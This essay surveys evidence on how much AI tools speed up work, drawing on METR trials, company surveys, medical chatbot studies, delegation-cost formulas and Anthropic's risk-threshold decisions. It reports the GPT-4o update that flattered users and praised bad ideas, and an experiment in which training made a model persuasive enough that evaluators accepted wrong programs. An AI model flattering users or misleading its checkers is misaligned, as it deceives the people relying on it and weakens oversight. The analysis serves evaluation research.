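The measured slowdown of 19% has a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so the trial only just rules out no effect. The evidence that the developers misjudged the effect is stronger, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, they believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

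These figures are for the tools of early 2025 and don't show how current agents affect a developer's work. They are still useful because the researchers both asked people about a benefit and measured it, which is rare.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI. They knew their own code very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the tools lacked the unwritten knowledge that a long-time contributor has. Finally, much of the AI's output wasn't good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote.

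There is little evidence that the developers slowed down because they were new to Cursor, although only 44% had used it before. Those who had slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But 16 people are too few for firm comparisons between subgroups, and the researchers warn against relying on any one explanation.

Developers may also have done more with AI than the task required. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use it. Yet those who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less, so the extra work probably isn't the main cause of the slowdown. The sample may have been unusual too, because developers who depend heavily on AI had a reason to avoid a study that would forbid it half the time.

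The result therefore applies to experts working to high standards on mature code they know well. Becker and colleagues say that the same tools might have greatly sped up a small new project or work on unfamiliar code. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Peng and colleagues, AI sped up the writing of a very basic web server by 56%, but any model's training data contains many examples of that task.

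### What the developers misjudged

The developers misjudged how much difference AI made, but they were reasonably good at estimating how long tasks would take. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* found much the same in small everyday tasks, in three studies with 2,691 people. Participants expected to need 99 seconds working alone, and people who did the tasks alone took 94. Participants expected AI to save 56 seconds, but it saved about 7.5. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI were 10 seconds slower, partly because typing a prompt took too long for such small tasks. Using AI didn't correct this overestimate. Participants assigned to start with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone, and were more inclined to believe it saved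 time.

Effort may explain some of this. People assigned to use AI in the second study rated the work at 1.74 on a seven-point scale of mental effort, compared with 2.36 for people working without it. Some of METR's developers also said that AI made their work less tiring. People who find a job less tiring with AI may misjudge how long it took, even if they are right that the tool helped.

The economists and machine-learning experts had a detailed description of the trial, yet they overestimated the benefit by more than the developers did. Benchmark scores had also encouraged optimism. The trial is therefore evidence against guessing AI's effect on work from any indirect measure, not only from impressions. It is much weaker evidence that the developers misjudged the model's abilities, because a developer can know exactly which functions a model can write and still forget the twenty minutes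 spent fixing one of them.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

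By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because the coin toss might require them to do those tasks without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

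The missing tasks matter because they were probably the ones on which AI saved the most time. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI shortens seven of them by 10% and three by 80%. AI saves 31% of the time across all ten. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, it measures a saving of only 10%.

Agents also made it harder to measure the time spent on each task, because a developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. Some developers produced work of different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of tasks because they had it.

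METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration". Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, so they don't establish this on their own. Together with the interviews and the likely direction of the bias, they make it reasonable to believe that AI was speeding up these developers by early 2026, but the size of the effect is unknown. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, finds an overall speed-up of 6%, which rises to about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately favoured high values and doesn't offer the 20% as a best guess.

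METR has since piloted a design that gives people no reason to refuse, because every participant gets AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, which randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that a newer model can help people more, at least on a task whose result a computer can measure. The pilot didn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI.

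### Estimating hours from transcripts

Another way around the problem is to estimate time savings from records of work people have already done. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It used GPT-5 to estimate, from a shortened version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. It measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed something. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the time with AI gave savings factors from about 1.5 for one employee to 13 for another.

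METR treats the factors in that range as a soft upper limit. It checked GPT-5's estimates against only 34 human estimates, and GPT-5 was typically off by a factor of two or three, usually on the high side. The transcripts also leave out everything people did without the agent. Someone who spends four hours with an agent at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings has done 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a factor of 2.5. The employee with the highest factor kept more than two agents running at once on average, and some of that extra work may have been worth little.

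When METR asked several of these employees how much faster they had been, they all gave lower figures than the estimate from the transcripts. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, participants overestimated the benefit. METR's staff know that trial well, so they may be unusually cautious.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applied a similar method to 100,000 conversations. Claude estimated that the tasks would take an average of 90 minutes without AI and that it had cut the time by about 80%. The transcripts don't include any time users spent checking the answers afterward. Epoch AI used AI judges to estimate the engineering effort behind OpenAI's Codex. It calls the implied saving an upper bound because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

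### Faster at what?

People change what they do when some of their work takes less time, so "speed-up" can mean more than one thing. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing code changes. At first, each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer produces four documents and eight code changes.

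The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies in between, and its size depends on how well extra code makes up for missing documents. METR uses a simple formula:

$$\text{value} = \sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{code changes}}$$

By this formula, value rises from 4 to about 5.7, an increase of 41%. The three answers differ much more if a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

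| Measure of the gain | Code changes 2 times faster | Code changes 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value produced | 41% | 124% |
| Time saved on the new tasks | 50% | 200% |

Transcripts record the new tasks, so they tend to give the highest of the three figures. METR's ordering depends on people knowing where AI helps and dividing their time accordingly. The developers in the 2025 trial didn't know where AI helped, so the true gain in value can fall outside this range.

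METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it easy, such as building an elaborate dashboard that nobody needed. When it checked eight code contributions by one employee, it found that work the employee wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

In a later note, METR (2026) considers how much more valuable a researcher becomes by producing eight times as much code. In the standard Cobb-Douglas model from economics, the researcher's value rises by a factor of $8^a$, where $a$ is the weight of code in their work. If $a$ is one third and everything else stays the same, eight times the code doubles the value. The gain is smaller if extra code is of little use without more experiments and thought. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports a study with a similar result, in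 which developers with AI wrote much more code, but the amount of new software they released didn't rise as much.

Workers seem to distinguish between speed and value when asked about both. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. Even these lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

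### Microsoft engineers, apprentices and consultants

Companies can observe far more people than a trial can recruit. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They estimate that engineers who adopted these agents merged about 24% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) than they would have otherwise. The increase lasted through the four months, so it wasn't just a novelty effect. The engineers already had other AI tools, so the 24% is in addition to any effect of those tools.

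The agents weren't assigned at random, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers worked out what the same engineers would have done without them. The researchers also say that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers. An agent's popularity isn't good evidence that it works either, since people adopt these tools partly because their colleagues do. Engineers had about three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it.

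Randomised experiments in other jobs mostly find gains, but the gains depend on the task. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports an experiment with 128 employees of a multinational industrial company. AI made them faster at every task. It improved the quality of their work when they had to create or package knowledge, but lowered it when they had to acquire knowledge. Measuring only speed would have missed this drop in quality.

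Less experienced workers may gain the most when AI lets them attempt new tasks. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly selected some of 673 German IT apprentices to have access to AI. On tasks beyond their training, AI raised the apprentices' productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points, and immediately afterwards those with access understood the tasks as well as those without.

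In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a similar trial with 573 consultants, using data-science problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve by itself. Consultants with ChatGPT outscored those without it but didn't match expert data scientists. They were no better at technical questions once they had to answer without ChatGPT. Testing the model alone would have shown that it failed these problems, but not how much it helped the consultants.

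### Medical advice with and without a patient

A test without users can also make a model look far more useful than it is. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied a task done mostly through conversation. Someone who feels ill describes the symptoms to a chatbot and has to decide whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance.

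Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed which of five courses of action was right for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK and assigned them at random to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

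The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

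People given a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 users had begun with only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those added more later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The users' final lists were 39% correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

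The illnesses were invented, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully or less carefully. The models date from 2024 and were mediocre at choosing a course of action even by themselves. The result may not hold for current models, which need to be tested separately.

The gap also appears among doctors. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians reasoned no better about diagnoses with a language model than with their usual resources, although the model did well alone. The trial tested doctors on a different task, so it isn't a replication, but it makes it harder to blame the failure entirely on the public's lack of medical knowledge.

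Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, almost 16 months later. Developers can replace a model several times in that period. Quicker tests could keep up, so the researchers checked whether two of them would have predicted the results with real people. One was a set of medical licensing exam questions matched to the ten scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions matched to a scenario, while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself.

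The other test replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they either always or never chose the right course of action. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how hard real people found it. A developer could have run this test on every new model within days, but the simulation would have missed the problems that the slower trial found.

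## How developers, evaluators and investors choose a measure

Few people choosing a model can wait sixteen months for a trial with real users. They need a figure they can get this week, and the right one depends mostly on what happens to the model's mistakes.

### Checked work and unchecked work

Suppose a task takes an employee $H$ hours, and an agent gets it right with probability $p$. The employee spends $c$ hours checking the agent's work and redoes the whole task if the agent has failed. Delegating then costs $c + (1-p)H$ hours on average, so it saves time when

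$$c + (1-p)H < H, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{H}$$

If a task takes a person eight hours and checking the agent's work takes one, trying the agent first saves time on average if it succeeds more than 12.5% of the time. An agent that succeeds half the time cuts the person's average time from eight hours to five.

Now suppose nobody checks, and each failure does damage that costs $L$ hours. Delegating costs $(1-p)L$ hours on average, so it pays when

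$$p > 1 - \frac{H}{L}$$

If a failure wastes 200 hours, perhaps because shareholders received a wrong total, the agent has to succeed more than 96% of the time at the same eight-hour task. A 50% time horizon is therefore quite informative if someone will check the agent's work, but nearly useless otherwise.

Both formulas assume that running the agent costs nothing, that a failed attempt is worthless, and that the employee never makes the costly mistake. (If the employee made it 2% of the time, the second threshold would fall from 96% to 94%.) The assumption that matters most is that the checker catches every failure. If the checker misses a share $m$ of them, and each miss costs $L$, delegating pays when

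$$c + (1-p)\left[(1-m)H + mL\right] < H$$

With the same figures as before, the threshold rises very quickly.

| Share of failures the checker misses | Success rate the agent needs |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 93% |

The bottom row is plausible. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted 48% of the wrong programs after training had made the model more persuasive. A manager needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes and how often the checkers miss them. The manager can test the checkers by adding a few known errors to the work they review.

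Once an agent passes the 96% threshold, delegating beats doing the work by hand, but checking the agent's work can still save time. If nobody checks, an agent that succeeds 97% of the time causes six hours of damage per task on average. A perfect one-hour check reduces the average time lost to about 1.2 hours, including the check itself. On these figures, checking remains worthwhile until the agent succeeds about 99.5% of the time.

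### When one success is enough

For some purposes, a very low success rate is enough. If an agent finds a proof on 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of finding at least one. Much the same applies to looking for a security hole, since a failed attempt usually wastes little time or money and a successful one is obvious. The relevant measure in these cases is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The 1% average would badly understate the agent's usefulness.

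People who test for dangerous abilities therefore worry more than buyers do about underestimating an agent. A buyer who makes that error loses some savings, but an evaluator who makes it, perhaps because of a poor scaffold, may help to put a dangerous system on the market. Showing that an ability is absent also takes as many runs as showing 99% reliability. Even after 300 failures in a row, the success rate could be close to 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 300 tries would probably succeed at least once.

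In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. The model's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision largely to its skill at cybersecurity, including finding and exploiting previously unknown holes in major operating systems and web browsers. The model's best-case ability at such tasks mattered much more to the decision than how often it failed.

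### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer's measures can also disagree just before a launch. In April 2025, OpenAI had an update ready for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update's results in offline tests, which use fixed questions, looked good. So did the results of an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. But some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off.

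OpenAI relied on the numbers and released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users quickly began posting conversations in which the model flattered them and praised plainly bad ideas. On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that the launch had been the wrong decision. The company had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The A/B test couldn't reveal the problem because it recorded whether users liked the model, and people often like being flattered.

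The A/B result consisted of impressions too, so this case doesn't show that impressions work better than measurement. OpenAI had to weigh the quick reactions of many users against the more considered reactions of a few experts. Some of the experts had noticed a change in tone, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. OpenAI also hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If that happens at every other launch, their unease was weak evidence, and ignoring it was a more reasonable mistake than it looks in hindsight.

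OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to early versions, and announce even small updates. The promise to add sycophancy tests is probably the most useful. Testers can notice that something is wrong, then measure how serious it is by giving the model a hundred questions in which the user states a mistaken opinion and counting how often it agrees.

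### Anthropic asks its staff

Anthropic has used impressions for a more consequential judgement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous abilities, requires it to decide whether its models can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The company's task tests stopped being much help once the models did too well on them. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, said that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research were close to saturation when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025. He said heavy users at the company reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of more than 3, but he suspected that these figures were inflated.

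For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic concluded that the model could not, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but objected to using the survey of 16 employees to support it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown complete agreement that replacement was unlikely. The survey's title named the risk level that the company hoped to rule out, and the crucial question appeared in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see".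 METR also doubted that people could judge AI's effect on their own work at all, because the developers in its 2025 trial had judged this so poorly.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One participant had never directly answered the question, so METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a "no". METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, although it had only summaries of the exchanges. But a company that rechecks only the worrying answers will tend to get a more reassuring result, even if every conversation is fair.

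METR recommended a bigger sample, neutral wording, and either an option for a chance below 1% or letting people write any percentage. It also thought the survey asked about the wrong event. AI could greatly speed up research by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, without replacing any employee in the survey's sense.

METR based its judgment that the risk was low mostly on evidence from elsewhere. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. Evidence from public use is strong, but it becomes available only after a release.

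The judgement became harder with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic investigated some early claims that the model had made large contributions to research and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. This is a good reason to investigate impressive anecdotes before repeating them. But an estimate can only fall if nothing else is investigated, so a fairer review would also look for contributions that nobody had credited to the model. Anthropic found that the model's gains were above the earlier trend, attributed them to causes other than AI-assisted research, and said it was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any previous model.

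Anthropic also reported a productivity gain of about 4x from Mythos. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes almost the reverse of METR's complaint. It considers surveys of employees and managers one of the best available ways to measure acceleration, especially for models that the public can't use, and criticizes Anthropic for disclosing so little about this one. Without the survey questions, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether "4x" meant four times as much code, four times as much useful research, or something vaguer.

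These criticisms are compatible. An employee who uses an unreleased model every day has information that outsiders lack, but a badly worded survey fails to capture it.

### From hard tasks to company records

METR's own methods have moved in the same direction, because it too ran short of hard enough tasks. In June 2026, it gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to quickly set an upper bound on the model's ability (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR couldn't set an upper bound from the results. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded, partly from information supplied by Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

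By September, the company's information had become the main evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview with an employee who tracks AI research ability, and background trends. It supplemented these with its own tests, run over ten working days. Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human researchers and cited METR's findings as consistent with this. The findings were consistent with that judgment, but they were less independent than those of a typical outside test because so much of the evidence came from Anthropic.

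That month METR also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5. It asked whether using the model would now dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Task tests help mainly with the first question. An evaluator needs the company's records to answer the second, because it concerns what has already happened inside the company.

METR published two kinds of assessment in November. The summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 contains observations from 23 September. METR (2026) thought the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based on the model's score in the contest to train a small language model quickly and Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR considered it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

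The larger investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, covered the whole company. A small METR team studied internal benchmark scores, training data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

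The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) give the figures METR got by analysing it in different ways.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
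| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it |

The benchmarks alone don't settle much, because most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR reached "about twice" by adding evidence that readers mostly can't see, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could reveal that the redactions existed and where they mattered, and it acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share.

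Even the best-informed outside assessment of AI's effect on research is a structured impression, formed by people who had an unusual amount of data. It is more than guesswork, but it isn't a measurement in the way a task-completion rate is.

The choice of measure mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a cutoff. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated once it observes or expects twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic said research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa, the private version of the report had a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.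 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a policy that treats them differently makes the decision depend on rounding.

In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company generally handles such thresholds by gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes". He added that most of the resulting decisions are good, but he objected to the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed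 this threshold.

### Twelve times faster, or twice?

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Technical workers in METR's earlier survey gave much lower estimates. Even for March 2027, the typical respondent expected AI to make their work only 2.5 times as valuable.

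Cotra shows how a 12-fold gain in individual productivity could coincide with a twofold gain in the pace of progress. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each source normally supplies one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power grows as before, better methods must supply three units instead of one.

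Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers, and experiments also need computing power. Cotra uses a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight:

$$\text{new methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{research labour} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}$$

Tripling the left side without more computing power requires nine times as much research labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

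The agreement with the polls is weak evidence for the model, because its answer depends heavily on the weights. Tripling the output would take about five times the labour if labour had a weight of two-thirds, and 27 times if it had a weight of one-third. A model this flexible could fit almost any poll. It is more useful for showing that employees' reports about their own speed can't be compared directly with the company's rate of progress.

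In METR's note on the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic, every economic model Thomas Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code was as good and concise as the old. METR labels this his opinion and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

### What laboratories and investors say, and what they do

Developers choose different evidence when they are selling a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with feats: three working electronic devices designed from scratch, two open problems in black-hole physics solved, and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem produced in 30 hours. It then reports that testers found the models communicated more clearly, that output is up to 30% faster, and that the price is lower. Feats show what a model can do at its best, which is of little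 use to a manager who wants monthly reports that don't need checking.

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. In a passage reposted by the website Ftrain, Anthropic contrasts this estimate with its own usage records, in which even a 99.9th-percentile turn by its coding agent lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because a time horizon isn't a running time and real users interrupt the agent. Usage data show what people let an agent do, which depends on their trust and habits as well as the agent's ability.

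Investors can use revenue as a measure instead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* treats the revenue of the leading AI companies as a sign of how much value their models provide. That revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Todd argues that competition from free models keeps prices down, so revenue is more likely to understate value than to overstate it.

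The rising growth rate is weaker evidence of faster progress than it appears, as Todd recognises. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. If one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5 times a year, and another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.4 times in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Revenue also depends on marketing, on how many people have heard of the product, and on customers who don't yet know whether it works.

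Some investors judge AI progress by its economic results. In December 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In a podcast interview in February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' announcements of AGI milestones as benchmark hacking and said he would look for much faster growth in the world economy.

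Laboratories' spending reveals more about their priorities than their launch announcements do. They pay Arena for evaluations, and Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for Arena's voters, so preference votes clearly matter to them. OpenAI also paid for thousands of hours of expert work to build and grade GDPval. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported on a memo in which Sam Altman told staff to pause side projects and improve ChatGPT, partly by making better use of signals from users. OpenAI still saw such signals as worth pursuing seven months after a reward built on them had contributed to the sycophancy failure.

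These actions don't establish which measure decided any particular investment, since a company may build a benchmark for publicity and an investor may cite revenue to justify a purchase made on a hunch. But they make it unlikely that any large developer relies on a single kind of evidence.

### Which evidence should come first?

Rabanser and colleagues would start with repeated tests of performance and reliability. The main advantage of these tests is that other people can rerun them and argue about the details. An evaluator who disputes a score can point to the broken task instead of only reporting a different impression. But it is hard to find enough of these tests. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November update that abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure", and METR's experience with Mythos 5 illustrates why.

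OpenAI after the GPT-4o episode, Mollick with his job interviews, and Redwood Research with its case for staff surveys all want structured impressions alongside tests. Testers can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic seems to agree, since it added an "Impressions" section to its system card for Mythos Preview, explaining that formal evaluations often miss the subtler parts of a model's character. It filled the section with outputs that staff found striking or amusing, so they are not a representative sample. People who collect impressions can also easily steer them toward the answer they prefer.

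Nadella and Todd look at results in the economy instead of either measure. The medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues partly supports them, because neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real users would do. But outcomes are hard to measure too. METR's follow-up to its developer trial missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most, and METR (2026) called the resulting data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown.

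*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track a set of measures together, including test scores, staff surveys, how researchers spend their time, the number of researchers, and the share of spending that goes to computing rather than people. Each is a poor guide alone. For instance, staff might report a large speed-up out of enthusiasm, but enthusiasm would not explain it well if they also spent much less time writing code and the company hired fewer engineers. In the researchers' own example, a company should worry about safety if it uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-produced research.

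This is sensible for a company that can afford it, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between measures just before a launch. In that case, how much harm a wrong decision would do, and whether anyone can reverse it, should count for more than which measure is usually the most accurate. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, so it could learn from what happened to users, even though the release went badly for some of them that week, but a developer can't undo a security hole that attackers have already used.
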